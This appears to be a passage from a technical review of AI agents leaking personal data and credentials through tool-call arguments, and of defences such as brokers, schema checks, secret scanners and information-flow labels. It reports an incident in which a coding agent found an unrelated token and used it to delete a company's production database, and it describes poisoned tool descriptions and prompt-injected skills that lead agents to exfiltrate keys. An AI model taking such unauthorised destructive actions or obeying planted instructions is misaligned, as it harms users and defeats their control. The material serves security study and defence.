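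GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool result that impersonated the user (0.3%) or that contained instructions in a false error message (1.3%), but it filled in the unnecessary parameter in 98.75% of cases. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions probably does little to stop it from filling in parameters a tool doesn't need.

But the parameter in the benchmark's published example asks for the model's name, which isn't secret. A model that gives its own name may still refuse to give a private key. The 76.5% therefore shows that models readily fill in parameters the task doesn't need, but it doesn't measure how often they would hand over a credential. The parameter-binding scenario in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests is the closest recent evidence, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a parameter's name.

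Blocking the extra parameter can also interfere with the task. Zhang and colleagues tried a classifier that detects risky calls and found that it lowered both attack success and the share of tasks completed. If the host removes a required parameter, the call may fail.

### How much agents volunteer

Four research groups have measured unnecessary data in tool arguments. Besides the three already mentioned, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, studied agents that handle medical, financial, legal and corporate records. Each group counted something different:

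| Test | Models | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Xu | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | A call with at least one unnecessary sensitive item | 81–88% of calls |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Five models from 2024 | A field outside the permitted set sent to a tool | 62–86% of scenarios |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | A field that was neither intended nor necessary | 38% of requests |
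| Fu and Fu | Four models from 2026 | A value sent without the confirmation or permission it needed | 84% on standard tasks, 76% on high-risk ones |

Li and Xu report an average of 5.88 sensitive items per tool call, about 3.7 of them unnecessary, which is their best-known result but isn't in the table. They simulated the models with programs that varied prewritten calls according to fixed rules, and they used scenarios chosen to involve sensitive matters.

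In the live test, Li and Xu gave three real models 20 everyday requests, each containing some personal information. The average call included about one unnecessary item. All three models put the therapist's name in the title of a couples-counselling appointment, and all three told a manager about the user's panic attacks when asked only to request a day off. The models were somewhat selective, sending between 35% and 41% of the unnecessary items they could have sent.

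Li and Xu then told the models to minimise sensitive data and gave them examples. The share of calls with an unnecessary item fell from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o and from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama. These percentages are rough because they are based on just 20 requests.

El Yagoubi and colleagues used a stricter standard. A typical scenario stored 29 sensitive fields, only three of which the task required. Two experts in the relevant profession rated every field to determine which were permitted. A scenario counted as a leak if even one forbidden field appeared in a tool argument, so high rates are unsurprising. Over 100 scenarios per model, GPT-4o-mini leaked in 62%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 74% and Llama 3.3 70B in 86%. The paper's headline figure of 68.9% instead covers leaks through final answers, messages between agents and shared memory.

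Half of the scenarios in the full benchmark include an attack, and El Yagoubi and colleagues don't give separate figures for tool arguments. The attacks may have made little difference, since data leaked in messages between agents in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. If tool arguments follow the same pattern, the agents volunteered most of the data they leaked there.

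The test by Lin and colleagues is the hardest to dismiss because the user requests named exactly which fields to send. The researchers built four agents with a total of 121 functions based on real MCP tools, and traced 608 routes from a function that retrieves data to one that sends it to an outsider. They generated about five requests for each route. A program then tracked the fields that the request had not named through the agent's calls, and three language models voted on whether each field was necessary.

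The agents sent unnecessary data on 347 of the 608 routes (57%) and in 1,158 of 3,035 requests (38%). In those 1,158 requests, 65% of the fields were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues later describe the 65% as a share of all transmitted fields, but it excludes the requests that contained no unnecessary data.

Leakage was concentrated on particular routes. Of the routes tested, 43% never leaked, while the others leaked in an average of 3.3 requests out of five. If each request had leaked independently with a probability of 38%, five requests would have exposed data on about 91% of the routes. Leakage therefore seems to depend heavily on which tools an agent combines, and a developer could look for the worst combinations before releasing an agent.

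Fu and Fu's results indicate that the problem has persisted in newer models. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus on 120 invented tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The models completed 93% to 100% of the tasks but often copied details such as insurance data or medical notes into the tool calls. None of the four groups tested the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so it is unknown how much data those models volunteer.

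### Why models send too much

The data in a model's context carries no labels showing who may see it. A file-reading tool may return a payment date, a card number and a security code as one block of text, even when an auditor is allowed to see only the date. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to tools that return whole records when the task needs one field. The model has to work out what it may share from the request and from its general knowledge of what people consider private.

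A tool's schema gives the model little help in deciding how much data to send. It can require a string for `location` without indicating that a city is precise enough. Shayesteh and Wilson, cited by Fu and Fu, examined 2,344 tool specifications written for OpenAI's GPTs and found that 36.9% had at least one loosely defined text field, such as one for notes or context. Such a field can accept a medical history as well as a seat preference. Li and Xu propose that MCP let tool authors mark the minimum data each argument needs. This could help honest authors prevent accidental leaks, but a dishonest one could mark everything as necessary.

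Fuller arguments also help with many tasks. A more detailed search often returns better results, and a complete address prevents a failed delivery. Leaving out a needed value usually causes a visible error, but adding an unneeded one causes none, so training a model to complete tasks does little to discourage over-sharing. Li and Xu call over-sharing structural for this reason, though they didn't test how training produces it.

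Yet extra detail can also make agents less successful. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant personal information from users' requests before giving them to agents that operate websites. Task success rose by up to 17.9%, which shows that agents don't always need to share more to do better.

Privacy instructions alone can make models too cautious. When Fu and Fu gave their four newer models such an instruction, the rate of improper disclosure fell to 8% or less. Task success also fell, to between 48% and 87%, because the models withheld data that the tools needed. The older models in Li and Xu's test mostly kept sending too much. The two tests used different prompts and tasks, so the difference isn't clear evidence of a trend, but in both the models had trouble telling which data a tool needed.

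### Rewriting a call

Li and Xu built ToolMinimize, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and edits each call before the host sends it. It searches the arguments for sensitive data, using patterns for things like phone numbers and a list of places that imply something private, such as cancer centres. It then uses the schema and some rules for common types of tools to decide what the tool needs. It can change a value in four ways:

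- Removal deletes an optional field.
- Generalisation makes a value less precise, for example by replacing a hospital's address with "New York, NY".
- Substitution inserts a harmless placeholder of the right format.
- Truncation shortens a value, such as a postcode or a pair of coordinates.

To measure the effect, Li and Xu gave each call a privacy cost. They multiply the sensitivity of each unnecessary item, from 1 to 4, by an exposure factor, which ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1.0 for an outside company with no data agreement, and then add up the results. Items the tool needs don't count. The cancer centre's name has a sensitivity of 4, and its street address and postcode have 3 each, so sending all three to an outside weather service has a privacy cost of 10, compared with 0 for sending only the city.

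They used four main metrics, shown here for 60 scenarios with the simulated models:

| Metric | Without ToolMinimize | With ToolMinimize |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls with any sensitive data (PER) | 100% | 56.7% |
| Average privacy cost per scenario (PCS) | 11.68 | 0.59 |
| Average share of sensitive items removed (DMS) | 0% | 62.3% |
| Scenarios whose arguments stay valid and sufficient (TCR) | 100% | 100% |

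Many calls still contain sensitive data after ToolMinimize is applied because some tasks need it; a flight booking, for example, requires the passenger's name. With real models, ToolMinimize reduced the average cost from 4.10 to 0.46. The starting figure was about a third of the simulated one, mainly because the simulated models filled in every optional field.

The perfect validity score means only that the edited arguments fitted the schema and kept the data that Li and Xu had marked as necessary. When they ran 20 scenarios against mock services, 16 gave equivalent results. In the other four, all requests for maps or directions, ToolMinimize had deleted an address that the service needed.

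ToolMinimize also removes only the data it detects. Its basic version detected only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and an optional language-processing component raised this to 73.9%. None of its ten categories of sensitive data is specifically for passwords or access keys. The basic version also doesn't edit the body of an email, since an email tool needs a body. For such cases, Li and Xu added a language model that evaluates each item in the text. This takes about 0.8 seconds per call, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for the basic version.

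### Keep, ask or hide

ArguShield, built by Fu and Fu, also intercepts calls, but it can involve the user. It breaks a call into values and checks where each one came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then marks each value "keep", "ask" or "hide". It sends "keep" values at once, holds back "ask" values until the user confirms them, and deletes "hide" values. If someone books a hotel, the dates they typed are "keep". A phone number copied from their profile may be "ask", and a home address the hotel doesn't need may be "hide".

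In the 120 tasks, this reduced the rate of improper silent disclosure sharply without the loss of task success that came with privacy instructions:

| | No protection | Privacy instruction | ArguShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper silent disclosure, standard tasks | 84% | 0–7% | 9% |
| Improper silent disclosure, high-risk tasks | 76% | 0–8% | 6% |
| Task success | 93–100% | 48–87% | 93–100% |

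The figures for task success assume a user who approves every request. The approved data still goes to the tool, but Fu and Fu don't count it as improper disclosure, so more data leaves the agent than the table shows. When they simulated a user who refused every request, task success fell only from about 97% to 93%, so most of the requests concerned data the tasks didn't need. Real users would probably tire of the requests, since ArguShield asked for confirmation of a fifth of all values.

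Most of the data that still leaked was minor, such as preferences and scheduling details. The improper disclosure rate for the most serious group, which includes credentials, medical data and government identity numbers, was 2.0% on standard tasks and 0.9% on high-risk ones.

The benchmark somewhat favours ArguShield, because Fu and Fu labelled its values with the same three categories that their system uses. They also tested ArguShield on 26 tool schemas from real MCP servers, where improper disclosure fell from 84% to 3%. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, an independent benchmark for web agents, improper disclosure fell from 75% to 13%, and task success fell from 97% to 94%.

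### Hard cases

Giving a password to a login tool can be justified, despite the password's sensitivity. If a user asks an agent to log in to their bank and the bank runs the tool, the password goes to a recipient that can already verify it. If another company runs the tool and logs in on the user's behalf, that company also learns the password, and many banks forbid customers to share it. If the bank has a say in who may receive the password, the call breaks its rules, even though the task can't succeed without the password. A better-designed tool would let the host supply the credential outside the arguments. Putting the password in a comments field would be a leak regardless of who ran the tool.

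A tool that summarises documents needs their text, but a file sent to it whole may also contain an access key that someone left in a note on page 40. The summary doesn't require the key, and the user has probably forgotten it is there. Sending the file leaks the key, even if the user asked the agent to send it. Software that recognises the key could remove it beforehand without affecting the summary. A confidential contract is more difficult, because removing its sensitive parts might leave nothing to summarise. Whether the contract may go to an outside company depends on the owner's rules, and an agent whose own model can write the summary may not need the tool.

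A debugging service may ask for the computer's environment variables. Some of them are relevant, since a program can fail because a variable is missing or points to the wrong folder, but the complete list often includes passwords and access keys. The names of all the variables and the values of a few harmless ones would usually be enough, so sending everything is a leak. Even when the fault is in a key itself, for instance because someone pasted it with a space at the end, the agent can check the key's format locally and report the result without sending the key.

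A shipping tool needs the user's street and house number if the parcel is going to their home. Replacing these with a city would ruin the delivery, much as ToolMinimize's deletions ruined the requests for directions. If the parcel is a present for a friend, the tool needs the friend's address and may not need the user's. An agent that fills in the user's address from their profile might leak it or even send the present to the wrong house. ArguShield would normally ask before using an address from a profile, which seems reasonable for a first order but tiresome for the twentieth parcel to the same house.

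## How credentials come within an agent's reach

A shipping company that receives an access key by mistake can use the account the key opens, whereas a home address would only tell it where someone lives.

A credential is data that proves its holder may use a computer system. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs send it with every request. An access token serves much the same purpose but often expires and carries limited permissions. Many services issue tokens through OAuth, which lets users grant a program access without giving it their password. Programs use a private key, such as the SSH key in the addition experiment, to sign messages and don't normally send it, but anyone who copies the file can produce the same signatures.

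Most API keys and many tokens are bearer secrets. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without further proof. A service therefore can't distinguish a thief from the owner, and the thief can read, change or delete whatever the token allows until it expires or someone revokes it.

A leaked key is less serious than a leaked diagnosis in one respect, because its owner can replace it, but owners often don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the leaked credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

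### Routes into the context

A model can copy a key into a tool argument only after reading it. The key is often in the host's configuration file, because many MCP servers need one for an outside service and users put it there. This is why the addition tool's description requested Cursor's configuration file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) names insecure configuration files as one of the two main ways long-term keys reach a server. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files that people had published on GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. It partly attributes this to popular setup guides that recommend pasting keys directly into the file.

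Keys also end up in other files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell start-up files, in project settings files and in configuration files that every account on the machine could read. An agent can come across any of these keys while looking for something else.

An agent can also get credentials from environment variables. A program normally passes its variables on to any program it starts, so an agent launched from a developer's terminal usually has the keys the developer set there. These keys enter the agent's context when it runs a command that lists the variables, which is an ordinary step in debugging. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the environment collects secrets from several services in one place, and that reading it does not appear in a log of opened files.

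An agent also reads the output of the programs it runs. If a script prints a token, perhaps because its author was checking that the login worked, the framework adds the token to the context with the rest of the output. Error messages can also include a key, because some services expect it in the web address of a request and some errors quote that address. Jones and Hardt advise against sending tokens this way, partly because software is very likely to log the address.

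Finally, users paste keys into the conversation. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports a search of 230,935 logged sessions of CAI, an open-source agent framework for security work, which found pasted credentials in 1,059 (0.46%). Typically, the user had pasted a block of settings that included keys and added a short instruction, such as to continue from a failed run. The agent then used the key in its next tool call. The share among ordinary users could be higher or lower, because CAI's users handle more keys than most people but should also know the risks better, and the search recognised only certain types of credential.

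Some secrets are in the model's context by design, such as the shopping-basket identifier that an MCP server gives it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) recommends that servers validate such an identifier on every request. If this validation includes checking that the identifier belongs to the logged-in user, a stolen identifier is useless to anyone else.

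Once a key is in the context, it is hard to know where it has been copied. Besides reaching the model's provider, the key may end up in logs, conversation history, the agent's long-term memory or code that the agent writes. It can also become public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that a scan of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found 572 matches for API key patterns in posts and comments by 101 agents, though a match doesn't show that the key was real or that it worked.

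### Secrets that only the server holds

An MCP server can use a credential that never enters the model's context. For example, when a user connects a local GitHub server, the host starts it as a separate program and passes it the user's token, usually in an environment variable. When the model calls a tool to list open issues, the server adds the token to its own request to GitHub and returns only the issues. Prompt injection can't make the model write out a token that isn't in its context.

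On a user's own computer, a token meant only for the server can easily end up in the agent's context. The host has to get the token from somewhere before it can start the server, and an agent that can open files or run commands can often read it from the same place. A remote server that stores tokens on its operator's machine protects them better from the agent, but the user has to trust the operator with them.

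*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines how servers get their credentials. Skverer's team at the security company Astrix collected README files, which contain a project's basic documentation, from 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify them.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Servers that need credentials | 88% |
| Servers that use static API keys or access tokens | 53% |
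| Servers that use OAuth | 8.5% |
| API keys supplied simply through environment variables | 79% |

These figures are rough because the model read documentation rather than code, and Skverer doubts the model's answers on whether a server needs credentials. The 88% seems to include the 26.4% of servers for which the model couldn't identify the type of credential. But even if all of those used OAuth, static keys would still be more common. The survey dates from October 2025, and practice may have improved since.

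OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of software security risks, ranks token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its Top 10 for MCP, and tool poisoning third. The first entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets that remain in a model's memory or in protocol logs. The list is still in beta, so the order could change.

### Credentials leaked by agent skills

The most detailed evidence on how secrets get into the context comes from agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions for the model, usually with scripts for it to run. Third parties often write skills, as they do tools. Many frameworks run the scripts directly on the user's computer, where they can access environment variables and configuration files.

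Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random 10% sample of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched these 17,022 skills for words and patterns associated with credentials, then checked whether the text or code handled credentials in a risky way, for example by passing them to a function that prints or sends data. This left 3,156 candidates.

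The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied fake credentials, each with a marker that identified the skill, and watched network traffic, written files and program output. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary request and three times with malicious instructions planted in the material it processed. Of the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behaviour, three reviewers judged 907 to be harmless, 437 to be vulnerable through carelessness and 83 to be malicious. The vulnerable and malicious skills make up 3.1% of the sample.

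The 437 vulnerable skills had four types of problem, and some had more than one:

| Type | Example | Issues | Vulnerable skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | A script prints a token | 1,007 | 352 (80.5%) |
| Hardcoded credentials | The author left a key in the code | 249 | 107 (24.5%) |
| Insecure storage | A command includes a password as an argument | 110 | 77 (17.6%) |
| Artifact leakage | A private key remains in a temporary file | 5 | 5 (1.1%) |

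Information exposure is so common mainly because skill authors leave debugging statements in their scripts. One Google Workspace skill printed the user's access token and refresh token (a longer-lasting credential for obtaining new access tokens). In conventional software, a developer might see this output on the screen and ignore it. An agent framework adds it to the model's context, and anyone who can influence the agent can then try to make it reveal the tokens.

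The 80.5% is a share of the vulnerable skills, not of all skills. The 352 skills are about 2% of the sample. After a token is printed, an attacker still needs a tool call or some other way to get it.

Chen and colleagues report that 89.6% of the 520 affected skills leaked credentials during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with their own classification, in which 237 skills leaked at most once in the three ordinary runs and counted as affected because of the runs with planted instructions, so at most 283 skills (54%) leaked consistently in ordinary use. The 89.6% figure may include any leak that required no special privileges.

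The count of leaky skills is probably too low. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in full, and it couldn't follow a secret that the script first copied into another variable. All the skills came from one marketplace, and other marketplaces may have different rates of leakage.

Searching stored code for keys is not enough to find these leaks, because in 76.3% of the affected skills the leak depended on both the written instructions and the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, adds that repository scanners examine stored files, whereas an agent can leak a secret in temporary output that nobody saves. Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from program output before it enters the context. This would catch the Google tokens where they do the most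 harm, but miss secrets with no recognisable format, such as many passwords.

Deleting a leaked key from the code leaves it usable in existing copies of the repository until someone revokes it. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after the researchers reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories.

One of the malicious skills advertised weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. The secret didn't have to pass through the model, so cleaning the context wouldn't have prevented the theft.

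### Keeping the secret outside the model

The main structural remedy is a broker, a program that holds the credentials and makes authenticated requests for the agent. With GitHub as the example, it works like this:

1. The user or an administrator stores the GitHub token in a vault, a protected store for secrets, and links it to a named connection and to GitHub's address.
2. The host gives the model the connection's name but not the token.
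3. To fetch the open issues, the model writes a call that names the connection and describes the request.
4. The broker checks that the request is going to GitHub's address, adds the token and sends it.
5. GitHub replies to the broker, which passes the issues back to the agent. The token stays outside the context.

The broker has to run where the agent's code can't read the broker's memory or files. In the healthcare design, it runs in a separate container next to each agent. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the broker adds the key and forwards them. The broker also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. Someone who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys.

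A weaker arrangement is to fetch the secret from a vault and pass it to the server. A free program from Astrix does this at start-up, through the server's environment variables. This removes the secret from the configuration file, but, as Skverer acknowledges, it grants as much access and lasts as long as before.

In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker, and they chose the configuration they tested. They ran code inside the environment where the company's agents work and tried to find the credentials for two connections, one to GitHub and one to FRED, a source of economic data.

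All 16 checks had the expected security outcome. The code made an authenticated request to GitHub but found no token in its 20 environment variables, in 12 common storage locations or in the request it had prepared. Three outside services that echo what they receive returned no credential, so the broker hadn't attached one to requests for the wrong address. A request to OpenAI failed, as expected, for lack of a key.

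The FRED connection never worked because FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to send it in a header. Nothing leaked, but the clean results from that half of the test are weaker evidence because the researchers never got an authenticated reply from FRED. They also didn't test redirects, a compromised destination or an agent under prompt injection. The test shows that the basic mechanism can work, but 16 checks by the manufacturer can't show how well it resists a determined attacker.

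A vault also puts many secrets in one place. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their hosted applications, and told affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues cite this case as a reason to plan for replacing keys even when a platform stores them centrally.

Some credentials can't easily go through a broker. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) includes one-time passwords sent by email among the credentials that agents handle. An agent that reads the user's inbox will read these passwords too.

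### Limiting what the access allows

A broker prevents theft of the key, but not misuse of the access the key gives. If the GitHub connection allows deletion, an agent under an attacker's influence can send a request to delete a repository through the broker, which will add a valid token. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to rate eight threats on a scale up to 25. They estimated that a vault would reduce the rating for pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the rating for connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

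An accident in April 2026 shows how much damage excessive permissions can do without an attacker. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. Notebookcheck reports that it looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The token was created for managing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation.

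A broker would have kept this token out of the file, but an agent with a Railway connection that had the same permissions could still have deleted the database through the broker. Railway recovered the data and now keeps deleted data for 48 hours before removing it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab presents an MCP server with short-lived tokens as an alternative to long-lived tokens on disk.

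A narrow scope would have prevented the deletion, because a token valid only for domains can't delete storage. A short lifetime alone wouldn't have helped, since the whole incident took nine seconds. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design that combines a narrow scope with a short lifetime. An agent that has to open a firewall port on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gets a temporary credential that allows only that type of change to that group of firewall rules. If AWS's permission system can't restrict the credential to a particular port, the broker checks the port before forwarding the request.

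Short token lifetimes mainly help against theft. If a token expires after 15 minutes, someone who finds it in a log the next day can't use it. The Google Workspace skill undermined this protection by also printing the refresh token, which a thief could use to get new access tokens. A broker that gives the agent a short-lived access token should therefore still withhold the refresh token.

Trail of Bits notes that many MCP tools need long-term API keys because the service behind them doesn't offer OAuth. For these tools, the choice is between a broker and a key that may stay valid for years.

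Bearer secrets are dangerous because anyone with a copy can use them. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker prevents this by tying each token to the identity of one running program, so a copy is useless anywhere else. When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the broker issues a new token with fewer permissions. A hijacked agent can still misuse its own token, but only within the permissions it carries.

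Someone still has to decide which permissions each task needs, and agents aren't good at limiting their own privileges. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a separate program could decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. Noyan used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. A small language model was trained on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions from the description, then tested on the other 100. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure that came with giving it every permission, weighted by how dangerous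 each permission was. Adding the model's prediction for the individual task raised this to 84.4%.

The second figure makes the system look better than it is, because it also counts permissions that the model wrongly removed. In 21% of tasks, the agent lacked at least one permission it needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a rate above 10% would be too high for a company to use the system to block tasks. An attacker who can alter the task description can also make the model grant more permissions than the task requires, because the model relies on that description.

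## Checking arguments before a call is sent

After the model writes the arguments for a tool call and before the client sends them, ordinary software on the user's side can read the call, change it or block it. ToolMinimize and ArguShield both work at this point. A check here has an advantage over any check on descriptions, because the model's reason for writing a value doesn't matter. A private key in the wrong field is a leak whether the model included it because of a poisoned description or without being instructed to.

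### What a schema can refuse

The cheapest check compares the arguments with the tool's input schema. Suppose an outside company runs an addition tool with this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "a": { "type": "number" },
    "b": { "type": "number" },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["a", "b"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A client can refuse the call if `a` is a word, `b` is missing, the note is longer than 200 characters, or the model has added a fourth field. The client can catch a fourth field only because of the schema's last line, since JSON Schema, the format that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses, otherwise accepts fields that the schema doesn't list. The MCP specification recommends this line for tools that take no arguments but leaves it out of its example of an addition tool.

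| Rule | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Text in a number field | Any text in a string field, or a secret rewritten as digits |
| Required fields | An incomplete call | Any leak; a hostile author can require the field they want filled |
| List of permitted values | Anything not on the list | A choice between listed values |
| Maximum length | Whole files | Short secrets, or long ones split over several calls |
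| No extra properties | Fields the schema doesn't name | Anything in the fields it does name |

A list of permitted values is the strongest of these rules. A field that accepts only "metric" or "imperial" can leak one bit per call. But `note` is free text, and a private key is a valid string. Many API keys have 40 characters or fewer, so they fit easily within the limit.

MCP requires servers to validate tool arguments, which protects the tool, but by then the user's data has already been sent. Rejecting a call can expose more data, because the specification advises clients to show a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. An honest server might use an error message to report that a departure date is in the past, but a hostile server can use one to claim that the note lacks the contents of a certain file, much as Kosman's calculator did.

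Only the client can validate arguments before sending them. LangChain declined to check them even against the tool's own schema, and that schema is the wrong standard if the attacker wrote it. The side note in Invariant Labs' experiment was a declared parameter, `note`, so a client that enforced the tool's schema would still have sent the call. The client needs its own narrower schema, in this case one without `note`. A company with twenty approved tools can write those schemas, but someone who installs a new tool every week probably won't.

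### Looking for secrets in the text

Companies have long scanned outgoing email for confidential material, a practice known as data loss prevention, and a host can scan tool arguments the same way. The most reliable method is to search for known formats. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, and private key files usually open with a standard header line, so a match is rarely a coincidence.

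For keys without a known format, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A random 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols scores about 4.8 bits per character, while ordinary English prose scores a little over 4. A hexadecimal key uses only 16 symbols and can't score above 4, so the scanner needs a separate, lower threshold for hexadecimal strings.

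Many harmless strings, including file fingerprints and order numbers, are as random as credentials. MCP adds more, because under its specification servers without a login should use hard-to-guess identifiers for things like shopping baskets. A scanner that checks only the text can't determine whether the model is returning such an identifier to the right server or leaking it to another.

Scanners also miss many secrets. A password made from a pet's name and a year has no special format and looks like ordinary text. Scanners can miss a key if the model writes it backwards, encodes it or puts spaces between its characters. A host that stores the user's keys can search for those exact values with very few false alarms, but it will miss keys altered in these ways. Tests of format or randomness can't recognise confidential information written in plain English, such as a merger plan.

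Measured detection rates for credentials in tool arguments are hard to find. The nearest figure is for personal data, where ToolMinimize's basic patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers. Even a good scanner would raise many false alarms, because secrets are rare. Mayoral-Vilches found pasted credentials in 0.46% of logged sessions. If a scanner caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, only about 32% of the sessions it flagged would contain credentials. In many of that 32%, the user would have meant the agent to use the key.

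### Labels that travel with the data

Information flow control tracks where a value came from, regardless of what it looks like. Dorothy Denning published the method's basic model in 1976. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied the method to agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft.

In FIDES, every piece of data carries a label with two parts. Confidentiality concerns who may read the data, and integrity concerns whether an outsider could have influenced it. In the simplest version, each part has two levels:

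- public ⊑ secret
- trusted ⊑ untrusted

The symbol ⊑ means that data may flow from left to right but not back. For example, the agent may copy a public number into a secret report but may not post a secret number on a public website. When the agent combines two values, the result takes the stricter of their levels for both secrecy and trust. A summary of a secret contract and a public web page is therefore secret, and it is also untrusted if a stranger could have written the page.

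Two levels are too coarse for most offices, so a label can instead list the permitted readers. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both. Writing R(x) for the set of people who may read x, the rule for combining is:

R(x and y together) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The data x may go to a set of recipients D only if D ⊆ R(x), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. For a tool call, D must include whoever runs the tool and anyone to whom the tool forwards the data, such as the addressees of an email.

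### The same call under two kinds of labelling

Suppose a user asks an agent to open a settings file that only the user may read, and then to add 12 and 30 with the outside addition tool. The numbers come from the user's request, which FIDES treats as public by default. The agent prepares a call with both numbers and puts the file's contents in the note.

| Argument | Source | Permitted readers if the host tracks each value | Permitted readers if the host labels the whole context |
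|---|---|---|---|
| `a` = 12 | The user's request | Everyone | The user only |
| `b` = 30 | The user's request | Everyone | The user only |
| `note` = contents of the file | The private file | The user only | The user only |

The recipient is the company that runs the tool. If the host tracks each value separately, both numbers pass the check and only the note fails. If it labels the whole context, everything the model writes after reading the file gets the file's label, so even the number 12 counts as secret and the host has to block the entire call.

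Labelling the whole context makes sense because nobody can reliably tell which parts of it influenced a given word of a model's output. A model that has read a key could, for example, write the key's first two digits in place of the 12. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the cautious solution, which is to give the whole computation a single label that rises to cover everything the agent reads.

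Tracking each value works only if the model hasn't read the secret. FIDES can therefore put the contents of the file in a variable and show the model only its name. The model can still pass the file to another tool by using that name as an argument. The host looks up the contents and their label and applies the rule before making the call. FIDES refuses a forbidden call as a whole but tells the model about the violation, so the model can call again with only the two numbers. Under whole-context labelling, the second call would also fail.

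When a task depends on what the file says, FIDES can query a second, isolated model that has no tools, and store the answer in another variable with a suitably strict label. If the main model has to know the answer to continue, the answer can be limited to yes or no. A policy may allow such an answer because it carries only one bit, but an agent that asked 256 such questions could reveal a 256-bit key.

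The method also leaves some indirect leaks open. If an agent calls the weather tool only when a file mentions a merger, the tool's operator could learn about the merger from a call that contains nothing secret. Costa and colleagues accept this, because preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every call to an outside tool once the agent had read something secret.

### What FIDES costs in usefulness

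Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole-context labels, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

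Averaged over the four settings, whole-context labelling cut task completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did worse in the travel setting because the policy let many of the tools run on untrusted data anyway, so the variables only made the tasks harder for the model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the variables better and raised FIDES's travel score to 68%.

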